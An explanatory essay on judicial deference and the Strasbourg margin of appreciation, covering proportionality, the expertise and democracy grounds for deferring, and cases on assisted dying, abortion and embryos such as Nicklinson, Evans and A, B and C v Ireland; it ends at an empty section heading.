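# Margin of appreciation and judicial deference on contested empirical and moral questions

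## What courts do when they defer

A court defers when it gives weight to another body's judgment instead of deciding the question afresh. Courts defer most readily where the science is unsettled or citizens disagree on morality, and disputes about embryos, abortion and animals often involve both. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. It uses the term "margin of appreciation" for the discretion it leaves a state in restricting or securing a right under the European Convention on Human Rights. A court that defers holds that the other body could lawfully make the choice it did, whether or not the court thinks the law is a good one.

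### A ban on hunting with dogs

Suppose that a parliament makes it a crime to hunt foxes, deer and hares with dogs, as the United Kingdom Parliament did for England and Wales in 2004. People who hunt go to court. They argue that the ban destroys jobs and a way of life, and they rely on their rights to private life, assembly and property. (The British challenges failed, both at home and in Strasbourg.)

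The dispute is partly about what the fox feels. It may suffer badly through a long chase, or it may suffer little until the last few seconds, and a fox that a farmer wounds with a shotgun may fare worse than either. Evidence could in principle settle this, though at any given time it may be thin. But people who agree on all these facts can still disagree about how much the fox's suffering matters compared with a groom's job or a village's winter events, and no experiment can resolve that disagreement. A judge with firm views on both questions still has to ask who should decide them, since she may think the ban foolish but still think Parliament was entitled to pass it.

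"The matter is controversial, so the legislature should decide" is a common argument in this area, but it leaves open whether the controversy is about what the animal experiences or how much that experience matters morally. The difference matters because the usual reasons for deferring apply to different questions. The epistemic reason, that the other body is better placed to find or weigh the facts, applies to what the fox feels. The democratic reason, that elected representatives have the better claim to settle a moral disagreement, applies to how much the feeling counts. A court could, without inconsistency, examine the evidence of suffering closely and still defer on its moral weight.

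### The four steps of proportionality

Courts usually review such a ban using the proportionality test, which asks whether a measure serves a legitimate aim, is suited to it, goes no further than needed and strikes a fair balance. In his lecture *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality* (2026), Lord Reed, the President of the UK Supreme Court, traces the test from German administrative law into the case law of the European Union's court and the Strasbourg Court. UK courts formally recognised it only in 2001, after the Human Rights Act 1998 gave effect to Convention rights in domestic law.

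A much-used British formulation comes from *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), in which the UK Supreme Court considered a Treasury direction that shut an Iranian bank out of the British financial markets because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The majority asked four questions, which the UK Human Rights Blog's *Supreme Court – Measures against Iranian bank unlawful* (2013) quotes in full. Applied to the hunting ban, the questions are as follows.

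The court first asks whether the objective is important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right. Here the objective is to spare wild animals avoidable suffering. Few judges would call that trivial, but deciding how important it is requires a view about how much animals matter.

The court next asks whether the ban is rationally connected to its objective. If farmers will shoot or snare the foxes that hounds no longer kill, the ban reduces suffering only if foxes suffer less from being shot or snared than from being hunted. A legislature that never investigated what foxes feel has a weak case at this step.

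The court then asks whether Parliament could have used a less intrusive measure, such as licensing hunts, shortening the season or banning only the digging out of foxes that have gone to ground. Whether any of these would have been enough depends again on the facts about suffering, and on how much suffering Parliament was prepared to tolerate, which is not a factual question.

In the last step, fair balance, the court weighs the severity of what hunters lose against the gain to the interests the ban serves. Most of the moral disagreement falls within this step, so judges have most reason here to hesitate before replacing a legislature's answer with their own.

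Courts show deference in how closely they examine each question and how much proof they demand, rather than in a separate step. Both can differ from one step to the next. *Bank Mellat* shows that courts may still review decisions closely when the subject is sensitive. Courts usually give the executive a great deal of room on national security, but the majority insisted on what Lord Sumption called "an exacting analysis" of the factual case for the direction, and struck the direction down.

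### From *Handyside* to Protocol 15

The margin of appreciation is older than the Strasbourg Court. Spielmann's *Allowing the Right Margin* traces it to 1958, when the European Commission of Human Rights, which dealt with complaints before the Court existed, considered a Greek complaint about British emergency measures in Cyprus. The Commission allowed the British government "a certain measure of discretion", in French *une certaine marge d'appréciation*. The case concerned an emergency threatening the life of the nation, far removed from a moral dispute.

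*Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976) extended the idea to morals. Richard Handyside published the English edition of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish reference book for schoolchildren that included a section on sex. The police seized the stock in the spring of 1971, and the English courts convicted him under the obscenity statutes and ordered the books destroyed. He complained under Article 10 of the Convention, which protects freedom of expression but permits restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society" for purposes including the protection of morals.

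The Commission had split over how the Court should review such a complaint. The majority thought the Court need only check that the English judges had acted reasonably, in good faith and within the margin of appreciation. The minority wanted the Court to read the book for itself and judge it only against the Convention.

The Court took a position between them. It began from subsidiarity, the principle that states are primarily responsible for securing Convention rights and that the Court reviews a complaint only after domestic remedies have been exhausted. It then found no uniform European conception of morals, a point that later case law developed into the inquiry into European consensus. Finally, it held that national authorities, through their "direct and continuous contact with the vital forces of their countries", were better placed than an international judge to say what morals required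 and whether a penalty was necessary to protect them.

The Court said that the margin "goes hand in hand with a European supervision". It would examine the book and the evidence as well as the English judgment, and ask whether the national authorities had given relevant and sufficient reasons. "Necessary" was a stricter standard than "useful" or "reasonable", though it did not mean "indispensable". Applying these standards, the Court held by thirteen votes to one that there was no breach of Article 10, although most member states had let the book circulate.

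The "better placed" argument has some force for the question in *Handyside*, because English judges plausibly did know more than a bench drawn from all over Europe about the moral climate in which English schoolchildren would read the book. It would have similar force if Strasbourg had to judge what hunting means to an English village. It has much less force when the question is what a fox feels, because foxes' nervous systems don't differ between countries, and contact with the vital forces of a country doesn't help anyone understand them. A state may still know more than the Court about what a fox feels, but only because it has commissioned research or heard from experts, and a court can ask whether it did.

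Spielmann also lists less flattering explanations from the academic literature, such as the Court's shortage of resources and its inability to carry out difficult social and economic balancing. He adds that the word "margin" can mislead because it suggests that national authorities work only at the edges of interpretation. In cases where the Court restrains itself, they do most of the interpreting and the Court has the marginal role.

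The width of the margin often decides the case. Judge Malinverni, in a 2011 dissent that Spielmann quotes, wrote that the Court will generally find a violation when it declares the margin narrow, and that the state will usually be "acquitted" when it declares the margin wide. According to Reed, the width varies with the right at stake and its importance to the individual, the activity involved, the extent of the interference and the state's justification. It is fairly narrow for restrictions on political debate and much wider for economic policy and national security. Guido Raimondi, then the Court's President, told a Council of Europe seminar in 2016 that it is broader still for morality and bioethics.

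For decades the margin of appreciation rested on case law alone, since the phrase does not appear in the original Convention. In the Brighton Declaration of April 2012, the member states called for its inclusion. The Court's President at the time, Sir Nicolas Bratza, was not convinced that this would be useful, because the margin needs to stay flexible. The states went ahead with Protocol 15, which has been in force since 1 August 2021. It added a recital to the preamble affirming that states have the primary responsibility to secure Convention rights, "in accordance with the principle of subsidiarity", and that in doing so they enjoy a margin of appreciation, subject to the Court's supervision.

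The recital seems to have changed little. The Council of Europe's *CDDH Report on the First Effects of Protocol No. 15* (2025) drew on a search of 26,775 judgments from 2000 to 2024, about one in seven of which mentioned subsidiarity or the margin. Mentions peaked in 2014 and 2015, well before the Protocol came into force, and references to the margin have declined since 2020. The Court had cited the new recital in only about 23 judgments and 7 decisions. A court can defer heavily without mentioning either subsidiarity or the margin, so these counts are weak evidence of how much deference states received. The report also examined the leading judgments, which are better evidence, and found the core of the Court's approach unchanged.

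Governments returned to the subject on 15 May 2026, when all 46 member states adopted the Chișinău Declaration, a political text that grew out of complaints about deportation cases. According to the Council of Europe, it stresses the primary responsibility of states and describes the Court as a safeguard for people whose rights their own state has failed to secure. United Nations experts warned that a "potentially excessive margin of appreciation" should not become a way to justify breaches, as Cakirtekin (2026) reported in *UN experts raise concerns over Council of Europe migration declaration*. Jha (2026), in *Soft Words, Hard Borders*, argues that the declaration changes nothing in strictly legal terms. It could still influence how judges read the Convention, though the Court ultimately decides that (Strasbourg Observers, 2026).

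### Why a national court defers

A judge in London cannot rely on the reasoning of *Handyside* to defer, because she lives in the same country as the hunters and the legislators and cannot claim to be distant from them. The usual reason for her to defer is the separation of powers, under which the constitution gives some decisions to the legislature, some to the executive and some to the courts. Lord Reed made the point in his dissent in *Bank Mellat*, which the UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) discusses in detail. He reasoned that proportionality in a national court cannot simply mirror the Strasbourg version, because the margin of appreciation does not operate in the same way at home.

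The consequences of deference also depend on what a court could do if it did not defer. Under the Human Rights Act, a British court must read a statute compatibly with Convention rights if it can. If it cannot, it may declare an Act of Parliament incompatible, but the Act stays in force until Parliament changes it. The United States Supreme Court and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can invalidate a statute. Judges with that power have a stronger reason for caution, but their deference also deprives the losing side of a stronger remedy.

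British courts once leaned towards the view that a wide margin in Strasbourg leaves national judges free to decide the point for themselves. In *Re G*, a 2008 case about legislation that barred unmarried couples from adopting, a majority of the House of Lords thought that domestic courts could find a violation of Convention rights even if Strasbourg would have left the matter within the United Kingdom's margin. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in *Elan-Cane*, a 2021 case about the refusal to issue a passport with a non-gendered marker. Reed explains that judges who give a Convention right a more generous scope than Strasbourg does would create rights of their own and encroach on the sovereignty of Parliament.

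*Elan-Cane* leaves a gap in which no court could end up rigorously examining whether the legislature struck a fair balance. Strasbourg holds back because national authorities are better placed to decide, and a national court may then take that restraint to mean that there is no right for it to enforce. Parliament can still go further than the Convention requires, and a speech published by the UK Supreme Court describes Convention rights as "a floor, not a ceiling". That freedom is a decent safeguard for people who can vote, organise and lobby, but it offers little to a being that can do none of these.

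### Protective and exclusionary laws

The hunting ban is a protective law, meaning that it restricts people for the sake of a being whose moral status is in dispute. The people it restricts have rights, so they can challenge it in court, and the proportionality test fits their complaint because it begins with a limit on somebody's right. The court considers the fox only as part of the state's objective. If the court defers and the legislature was wrong, the hunters lose something they should have kept, but they can still campaign for repeal and come back with better evidence.

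An exclusionary law, by contrast, denies or withholds protection from such a being. The Animal Welfare Act 2006, which covers England and Wales, protects vertebrates but not lobsters, unless ministers choose to extend it. A cook who boils lobsters has no reason to challenge the law, and a lobster cannot bring a case itself. Someone would have to bring the case on its behalf, and would first have to persuade the court that a lobster can have a claim. The Strasbourg Court takes cases from individuals, groups, organisations and states. Judge Helen Keller told the Council of Europe seminar in 2016 that the Court had not decided whether even an unborn child is included in the word "everyone" in the Convention's right to life.

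So when a court holds that the matter lies within the legislature's discretion, it preserves a protection in one case and leaves it denied in the other. Mistakes are also harder to detect in the second case. Hunters notice and object when a court wrongly upholds a ban, but a wrongly upheld exclusion may not affect any voter, and most exclusions never come before a court.

A single statute can be both protective and exclusionary. The British hunting ban protects foxes but exempts the hunting of rats and, with the landowner's permission, rabbits. An argument that justifies deference to the ban's protection of foxes does not automatically justify deference to its exclusion of rats.

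Anyone who has to decide how much deference a law deserves can take the questions in this order:

1. Why should the court defer at all: because the other body knows more, or because voters chose it?
2. How wide is the discretion for this right and this subject?
3. Do the legislature's claims about the facts hold up, including any claim that the science is uncertain?
4. How carefully did the legislature deliberate?
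5. Which body made the decision, a parliament or a specialist regulator?
6. Has anything happened since that calls for a fresh look?
7. Did those who bear the cost have any voice in the decision?

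## Expertise and democracy as reasons for deferring

A court that defers should be able to say why, because the reason determines what could later end the deference. Judges often rely on both the epistemic ground (the legislature knows more) and the democratic ground (voters elected it) without saying which one justifies the decision. Assisted dying shows why the difference matters, since courts in London and Strasbourg have had to decide whether a legislature may deny it to people who clearly want it.

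### The two arguments

The epistemic argument runs as follows:

1. Whether the law is justified depends on a question of fact, such as how many vulnerable people would feel pressed into dying if the law allowed assisted suicide.
2. The legislature is more likely than the court to answer that question correctly, since it can commission research and hear any witness it likes, while a court mostly sees what the parties put before it.
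3. A body should give weight to the judgment of another body that is more likely to be right.
4. So the court should give weight to the legislature's answer.

The argument from expertise works only if the legislature used its advantages in gathering facts. A parliament that could have held an inquiry but didn't, or that held one and ignored the results, has no better claim to know the facts than the court. The argument also tends to weaken as evidence accumulates. When there is little evidence, the hunch of experienced legislators may be the best guide available. Once lawyers have cross-examined experts on twenty years of records from places that allow a contested practice, a judge may know as much about it as any legislator.

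The democratic argument has different premises:

1. Citizens disagree in good faith about a moral question, such as how far one person's wish to die should yield to the safety of others, and they have no agreed way of showing who is right.
2. The law has to adopt one answer anyway.
3. A decision by elected representatives gives citizens an equal say, and a decision by judges does not.
4. So the court should give weight to the legislature's answer even if it thinks that answer mistaken.

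Better evidence does not weaken the democratic argument for deference on moral questions, because the disagreement is not about facts. The argument does require that legislators decided the question under rules that gave the people affected a say. It therefore gives courts little reason to defer to a ban passed when few people could vote, and even less when the ban burdens beings that have no vote at all.

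### The scholarly debate

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gave the best-known defence of deferring on democratic grounds in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006). He assumes a society with working elections and courts, in which most people take rights seriously but disagree about what rights require. He argues that letting judges overrule the legislature doesn't remove that disagreement, because judges disagree too and settle the matter by voting among themselves. He argues mainly against the power to strike down statutes, which British courts do not have over Acts of Parliament. He also accepts that the argument may fail where his assumptions don't hold, for example where most people care little about minority rights.

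Aileen Kavanagh, a constitutional lawyer, had already answered Waldron's earlier work in *Participation and Judicial Review* (2003). She argued that people should choose political procedures mainly for their results, so if courts protect some rights better than legislatures do, an equal say is not enough reason to exclude the courts. Waldron responds that people also disagree about which results are good. His response is strong on abortion or assisted dying, but weaker on rights whose content hardly anyone disputes.

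George Letsas argues against deference in *Two Concepts of the Margin of Appreciation* (2006). He holds that a right protects a person against the majority's opinion of how she ought to live. When the Strasbourg Court finds no common European view of morals and leaves the matter to the state, as it did in *Handyside*, it gives the decision to the majority that the right was supposed to restrain. Waldron's argument suggests the reply that Letsas assumes an answer to the disputed question of how far the right extends. Letsas still seems right where the only reason for a restriction is that most people disapprove of the conduct. His objection has less force where the restriction protects others, and people disagree about whether embryos or animals count as others with a claim to protection.

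Kavanagh and Andrew Legg defend a more limited kind of deference. In *Defending Deference in Public Law and Constitutional Theory* (2010), Kavanagh argues that judges always owe the legislature some respect, but should give its judgment substantial weight only for particular reasons, such as the court's lack of expertise, institutional competence or democratic legitimacy. Legg develops a similar account for international courts in *The Margin of Appreciation in International Human Rights Law* (2012), in which democratic legitimacy, the common practice of states, and expertise affect how much weight the court gives the state's case within the proportionality test. Legg can therefore reply to Letsas that the court hasn't abandoned the right, since it still applies the test and may still find a violation.

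T. R. S. Allan doubts that courts need a doctrine of deference. In *Human Rights and Judicial Review* (2006), he argues that a legislature with good evidence and reasons can present them to the court, which will uphold the law on that basis. If the reasons are poor, he argues, a court that gives them extra weight because of who holds them has stopped protecting the right. Kavanagh replies that judges sometimes cannot tell how good the reasons are, and that it then matters who gave them. In *Judicial Deference and Judicial Review* (2011), Allan maintains that ordinary legal standards, applied to the facts of each case, already take account of expertise and the limits of what courts can do.

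The two accounts are closer than they sound, because both require judges to demand reasons and reject automatic submission. They differ most over what a judge should do when she has heard all the evidence and arguments and still can't tell whether the legislature is right. Kavanagh's account seems better suited to that situation, which is common where the science is unsettled.

### Can a court separate facts from values?

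Treating expertise as the reason to defer on facts and democracy as the reason to defer on values assumes that a court can tell facts from values. The philosopher Richard Rudner gave a reason to doubt this in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug is not toxic than that a batch of belt buckles is not faulty. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

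Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of five per cent has accepted a hypothesis about the probability, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), found similar choices earlier in the research, for instance when pathologists classify ambiguous slides of rat liver in studies of dioxin. Jonathan Birch proposes that experts assess the evidence of sentience while the public decides how to respond. *Sentience and society*, a commentary in *Mind & Language*, argues that his framework faces the same difficulty because it does not sufficiently account for values within the science.

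A court can still use the division, even though the argument shows that it is untidy. A legislature can say how likely it thinks a harm is and, separately, how much of that harm it will tolerate. The court can test the first judgment against the evidence and defer on the second. If a government says only that the evidence is "insufficient", it has combined the two judgments, and the court should ask what standard the evidence failed to meet and who chose that standard.

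### *Nicklinson*

The Suicide Act 1961 ended the crime of suicide in England and Wales but kept assisting suicide a crime, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. A stroke at 51 left Tony Nicklinson paralysed and able to communicate only by blinking and small head movements. After the High Court rejected his challenge to this ban in 2012, he refused food and died within days. His widow Jane continued the case with Paul Lamb, who could move only his right hand after a car crash in 1990. They asked for a declaration that the ban was incompatible with Article 8 of the Convention, the right to respect for private life.

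Nine justices of the UK Supreme Court considered the ban on assisting suicide in *R (on the application of Nicklinson and another) v Ministry of Justice* (2014). The European Court of Human Rights had already held, in *Pretty v United Kingdom* (2002), that Article 8 covers a wish to avoid a distressing and undignified end to life, but that states are primarily responsible for assessing the risk of abuse if they relax a ban. The claimants conceded that the ban had an important aim, protecting vulnerable people, and was rationally connected to it. They disputed whether it went further than needed and whether it struck a fair balance, which are the last two steps of the proportionality test.

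No English court had heard witnesses on the risks, so their evidence was second-hand. They relied heavily on a commission chaired by Lord Falconer, a supporter of reform, and on a Canadian trial judgment that a higher court had since overturned. The commission had found no evidence of abuse in the Netherlands, Oregon or Switzerland, but some prominent opponents of assisted dying had refused to take part. The claim had also changed. In the lower courts it was mainly for euthanasia, with someone else ending the patient's life, but in the Supreme Court it concerned a machine that the patient could trigger himself.

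All nine justices agreed that the ban fell within the United Kingdom's margin of appreciation. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2014) describes the next question as one of constitutional authority and counts a majority of five who held that the court had it. In Lord Neuberger's own summary, however, all nine accepted that a British court had the authority to consider the ban but disagreed about whether it should do so.

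| Justices | Should a court rule on the ban? | Declaration in 2014? | Main ground for deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumption, Hughes, Reed, Clarke | No, at least while Parliament was dealing with it | No | Democratic, supported by epistemic |
| Neuberger, Mance, Wilson | Yes in principle, after Parliament had a chance to act | No | Epistemic, with a limited democratic element |
| Hale, Kerr | Yes | Yes | Neither was sufficient |

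Lord Sumption gave three reasons for leaving the issue to Parliament. First, the choice between the sanctity of life and personal autonomy was a moral one on which society had no consensus. Second, Parliament had already made that choice, and had re-enacted the offence in 2009. Third, Parliament was better at handling complicated facts and could act on an instinctive judgment when the evidence was insufficient. The third reason is epistemic, but his conclusion didn't depend on it. He refused to encourage the idea that a better-prepared case might have succeeded, which he could not have done if he had deferred only because Parliament knew more. He accepted that things might be different if Parliament had "abdicated the task" of addressing the question, and Lord Clarke expected the courts to step in if Parliament refused to debate it. Both qualifications fit the democratic ground for deferring,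 which doesn't apply if Parliament hasn't made a decision.

The state of the evidence was decisive for Lord Neuberger, Lord Mance and Lord Wilson. Lord Neuberger thought that the ban gravely interfered with the claimants' rights and that the case for it was "by no means overwhelming". He suggested that a High Court judge might approve each request in advance, as judges already did in some cases about withdrawing life support. Lord Wilson listed 18 matters for that judge to examine. But nobody had tested the scheme, or even shown that the machine was reliable. Lord Sumption doubted that a judge would detect subtle family or social pressure any better than a doctor. Lord Mance held that the court could not reach a reliable conclusion about the risks without first-hand evidence and cross-examination.

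These three also wanted Parliament to consider the issue first, since a bill was already before the House of Lords. Lord Neuberger warned that if Parliament did not deal with the issue satisfactorily, there was "a real prospect" that a later application would succeed.

Lady Hale and Lord Kerr would have made the declaration at once. Lady Hale thought that a court procedure could identify people with a free and settled wish to die. Lord Kerr found no rational connection, even though the claimants had conceded that there was one.

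Inductive risk accounts for part of this disagreement. Lord Wilson, differing from Lord Kerr, said he could not find the ban disproportionate unless he was satisfied that an exception would carry only "an acceptably small risk" to vulnerable people. That rule determines who loses when the evidence is incomplete, and no evidence could show that it is the right rule. Lord Sumption described the underlying question as "how much risk to the vulnerable we are prepared to accept" to help people who are not vulnerable. Lord Mance agreed that this was a value judgment and would have given Parliament's answer considerable weight, but denied that it had to be conclusive, because Parliament itself had told the courts to apply Convention rights.

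Lord Sumption also argued that a national court should look at why Strasbourg left a matter to the state. If it did so because European values legitimately differ, as with abortion in Ireland, a national court has little room to find a violation. If it did so because national bodies understand local conditions better, those bodies have to assess the conditions. He thought assisted suicide had features of both. Lord Neuberger replied that British judges must in the end form their own view, relying on *Re G*. The Supreme Court later rejected that reasoning in *Elan-Cane*, which makes Lord Neuberger's starting point much harder to defend.

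### Parliament and Strasbourg after *Nicklinson*

The House of Commons rejected an assisted dying bill by 330 votes to 118 in September 2015. Noel Conway, who had motor neurone disease, then brought a new claim proposing that assisted deaths require a High Court judge's approval. The Court of Appeal dismissed it in 2018, and the Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal.

The European Court of Human Rights returned to the subject in *Dániel Karsai v. Hungary* (2024). Karsai was a 47-year-old human rights lawyer in Budapest with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which leads to complete paralysis while preserving the intellect (UK Human Rights Blog, *Karsai v Hungary*, 2024). Hungary's ban was "blanket and extraterritorial", according to the judgment's headnote, so anyone who helped him could not safely avoid it by going abroad. He argued that the ban violated his right to private life. He also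 claimed discrimination, because patients on life support could hasten their deaths by refusing treatment and he could not.

The European Court of Human Rights' *No right to physician-assisted death for Hungarian with motor neurone disease* (2024) reports that the applicant lost on both points by six votes to one. The Law Society of Ireland's *No right to assisted dying ruling by ECtHR* (2024) reports that the Court pointed to the potentially broad social implications of physician-assisted dying and the risks of error and abuse. These risks support deference on the epistemic ground, but better evidence from countries that allow the practice could weaken that support. The social implications partly concern what kind of society Hungarians want, which such evidence would not settle.

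In June 2025 the House of Commons passed a bill to allow assisted dying for adults in England and Wales with less than six months to live. The unelected House of Lords then proposed more than 1,200 amendments, according to The Straits Times' *UK lawmakers throw out Bill to legalise assisted dying*, and the bill ran out of time in April 2026. Lauren Edwards MP introduced a very similar bill that June, and Mondaq's *Assisted Dying Bill Returns To Parliament* (2026) describes the changes. The Commons rejected the new bill by 286 votes to 270 on 11 September 2026. MPs voted according to conscience and the government stayed neutral, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.K. lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026) reports.

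This history affects how strongly the democratic argument supports the ban. Between June 2025 and September 2026, a court that deferred to Parliament's choice would have been upholding a ban that the elected chamber had voted to relax. The September vote restored the elected chamber's support for the ban. The majority was only 16, but a small majority is enough for the democratic argument.

Even so, the recent bills would not have helped Mr Nicklinson or Mr Lamb, because neither man was terminally ill. Lord Neuberger had said he expected Parliament to debate people in their position explicitly, and he saw more justification for helping someone who faced many years of suffering than someone with a few months left. The government could argue that MPs who rejected the narrower bill would also reject a wider one. That is probably true of many of them, but some objections apply only to the narrower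 bill. Zubir Ahmed, an MP and surgeon, told the Commons that when he predicts whether a patient has six months to live, "I am as often wrong as I am right." This objection to a six-month limit would not apply to a law for people in Mr Lamb's position.

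## How Strasbourg set the margin on embryos and the unborn

A court that has a good reason to defer still has to decide how much discretion to allow. The Strasbourg Court has explained how it does this most fully in cases about embryos and pregnancy. Its usual list of factors appears in the European Court of Human Rights' *Evans v. the United Kingdom* (2007), a case about frozen embryos:

- How much the right matters to the person. The margin is narrower when a particularly important part of someone's existence or identity is at stake.
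- European consensus. The margin is wider when member states disagree about how important an interest is or how best to protect it.
- The moral sensitivity of the question, which widens the margin, especially where there is no consensus.
- The pace of science. In *Evans* the Court treated fast-moving medical developments as a further reason for a wide margin.

The Court also usually allows a wide margin when a state must balance competing Convention rights. It does not rank these factors, which often conflict because decisions about having children matter greatly to the people who make them and also divide societies morally.

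Moral sensitivity supports deference on the democratic ground. The pace of science seems to belong with the epistemic ground, but it helps a state only if its legislature follows the science more closely than the Court can. Rapid scientific change can also quickly make a law out of date.

### When life begins

*Vo v France* arose after a hospital doctor confused two patients named Mrs Vo. One was six months pregnant and had come for an examination on the same day that the other was due to have a contraceptive coil removed. The doctor pierced the pregnant woman's amniotic sac, and she lost the pregnancy. She wanted the doctor convicted of unintentional homicide, but France's highest criminal court held that the offence did not cover a foetus. She then complained to Strasbourg that France had failed to protect her child's right to life under Article 2 of the Convention.

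In *Vo v. France* (2004), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, the bench of seventeen judges that hears the most important cases, rejected the applicant's complaint by fourteen votes to three. The majority gave two reasons for letting each state decide when the right to life begins. Most states, including France, had not resolved the question, and European states shared no "scientific and legal definition" of when life begins.

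The Court thought it neither desirable nor possible to decide in the abstract whether an unborn child was a person under Article 2. It did not need to, because it found that France had done enough even if Article 2 applied. Mrs Vo could have sued the hospital for damages, and the Court held that the Convention did not require a criminal penalty for this kind of negligence.

The separate opinions suggest that the judges could not have agreed on an answer anyway. Rozakis, Caflisch and colleagues (2004), in *Case of Vo v. France*, voted with the majority but thought Article 2 did not protect the unborn as European law then stood, while two other judges in the majority thought it did. Ress (2004), in *Case of Vo v. France*, dissented because he believed France owed unborn children effective procedures against negligent killing and had not provided them.

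The Court's reference in *Vo* to a "scientific" definition makes the disagreement look more factual than it is. Embryologists largely agree about what happens at fertilisation, at implantation and later in pregnancy. States disagree about which stage should matter in law, and more embryology would not settle that. The judgment is therefore better understood as deference on a moral question.

*Vo* lets a state decide either way on whether the unborn is a person. The Court upheld French law, which did not protect the foetus under homicide law. Six years later, in *A, B and C v Ireland*, the Court said that a state could just as legitimately treat the unborn as a person and aim to protect its life. But *Vo* did not settle how much a state may demand of a pregnant woman to protect the unborn, because Mrs Vo had wanted to keep her child.

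### Rules for fertility treatment

Natallie Evans and her partner, whom the judgment calls J., learned in October 2001 that she had pre-cancerous tumours and that surgeons would have to remove both her ovaries. She asked about freezing unfertilised eggs, but the clinic did not do this, and J. assured her they were not going to split up. The clinic created and stored six embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The couple separated the following year, and J. asked the clinic to destroy the embryos. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 allowed either partner to withdraw consent until an embryo was implanted, and it made no exceptions.

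The Court held unanimously that the embryos had no right to life under Article 2, because English law gave them none and *Vo* had left the matter to national law. By thirteen votes to four, it also rejected Ms Evans's complaint under Article 8. It accepted that Article 8 protected her decision to become a genetic parent, but it also protected J.'s decision not to become one. The Court allowed a wide margin because the question was morally sensitive, the science was moving fast and national rules varied. In Denmark and France, for example, either partner could withdraw consent until implantation, while in Austria and Estonia the man could do so only until fertilisation.

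The four dissenters included Dean Spielmann, who wrote *Allowing the Right Margin*. They agreed that there was no European consensus and that the consent rule was acceptable in general, but objected that J. could still have children with somebody else, while Ms Evans had lost her last chance of a genetic child. They wrote that a case like this could not be decided on "a simplistic, mechanical basis", with the Court going straight from the lack of consensus to a wide margin and then to no violation.

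The dissenters were right that a wide margin does not remove the need to weigh what each person stands to lose. But the majority also had a reason that did not depend on the margin. An exception for cases like Ms Evans's would have required judges to compare her loss with J.'s, and the English Court of Appeal had called the two interests "entirely incommensurable". Under a rule without exceptions, both partners at least knew their legal position in advance.

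*S.H. and Others v Austria* concerned two infertile married couples. One needed IVF with donated sperm and the other needed donated eggs. Neither could have this treatment in Austria, where the law prohibited egg donation and allowed donated sperm only if a doctor placed it directly in the womb (Timmer, *S.H. and Others v Austria*, 2011). The Grand Chamber found no violation by thirteen votes to four (European Court of Human Rights, *Austrian ban on using sperm and ova donation for in vitro fertilisation*, 2011).

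The Court recognised a clear trend in Europe towards allowing donation for IVF. It said this emerging agreement did not decisively narrow the margin, because it reflected a stage in a fast-developing field of law rather than settled and long-standing principles, but it also told states to keep the area under review.

### Abortion in Ireland

In 2010 Ireland allowed abortion only where continuing the pregnancy put the woman's life at risk. Three women who had gone abroad for abortions challenged the law. The first, who was poor, had sought one for her health and well-being, and the second for her well-being. The third was in remission from a rare cancer and feared that pregnancy would bring it back.

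The Court compared Irish law with the laws of the then 46 other member states, and published its count in the European Court of Human Rights' *Reports of Judgments and Decisions* (2013). The first woman could have had a lawful abortion on health and well-being grounds in about 40 states, and the second on well-being grounds in about 35. Both could have had one on request in about 30, and only three states had stricter laws than Ireland. The Court called this a consensus among a substantial majority of states, but held by eleven votes to six that Ireland had not violated the rights of the first two women.

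Its argument was as follows:

1. *Vo* left each state to decide when the right to life begins.
2. The rights claimed for a foetus and the rights of the pregnant woman are inextricably connected.
3. So a state's margin in protecting the foetus necessarily gives it a margin in balancing the foetus against the woman.
4. So the way other states strike that balance cannot be decisive.

The Court added that the margin had limits and that protecting unborn life did not automatically justify a ban. It found that Ireland had stayed within those limits, relying on the "profound moral views" of the Irish people and on women's freedom to travel abroad for an abortion.

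The six dissenters in *Case of A, B and C v. Ireland* (Rozakis, Tulkens and colleagues, 2010) rejected the third step. They argued that the Court had confused when life begins with how to weigh a foetus's right to life against a woman's health and well-being. European states disagreed about the first question but largely agreed on the second. The dissenters also said this was the first time the Court had disregarded a European consensus because of a nation's profound moral views, which they called "a real and dangerous new departure". A post on the academic blog Strasbourg Observers (2010) also described the Court's treatment of the consensus as surprising.

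The dissenters seem right about the third step. A state that regards the foetus as a person will give its life more weight, but it still has to decide how much illness or distress a woman must endure to preserve that life. Even the majority accepted that a ban is not automatically justified, which would make no sense if the status of the foetus determined how to balance its life against the woman's interests.

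The evidence of Irish moral views was also rather old. The Court relied mainly on a 1983 referendum, although it pointed to later public consultations and thought the opinion polls too limited to show that views had changed. No referendum since 1983 had offered the Irish public broader access to abortion. In 2018 one did, and voters chose by about two to one to remove the constitutional ban. They may not have held that view in 2010, but the Court could not tell whether they did from a vote held 27 years earlier.

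### Embryos for research

Adelina Parrillo and her partner had five embryos frozen in Rome in 2002. He was killed the next year in a bomb attack in Iraq, where he was reporting on the war, and she decided not to have the embryos implanted. She wanted to donate them to stem-cell research, but a law that had come into force in 2004 made such research a crime. In *Case of Parrillo v. Italy* (2015), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found by sixteen votes to one that there was no violation of Article 8.

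The right at stake was less important than in the earlier cases because Ms Parrillo was not trying to become a parent. The Court accepted that Article 8 protected her choice about the embryos, which carried her genetic material, but held that donating them to research was not a core right. It also found no European consensus. It therefore allowed a wide margin, and noted that the Italian parliament had heard scientific and ethical arguments on both sides before passing the law.

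Sajó (2015), in *Case of Parrillo v. Italy*, cast the only dissenting vote. He conceded there was no consensus and that the margin was wide, but thought the majority had hardly examined whether the ban was proportionate. He said the government had not contested expert evidence indicating that nobody would ever implant these embryos, so the ban kept them frozen with no chance of life. Italy also allowed abortion and let its scientists use stem cells from embryos destroyed abroad. Sajó called this attitude "plainly irrational".

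### Incoherent and unlawful restrictions

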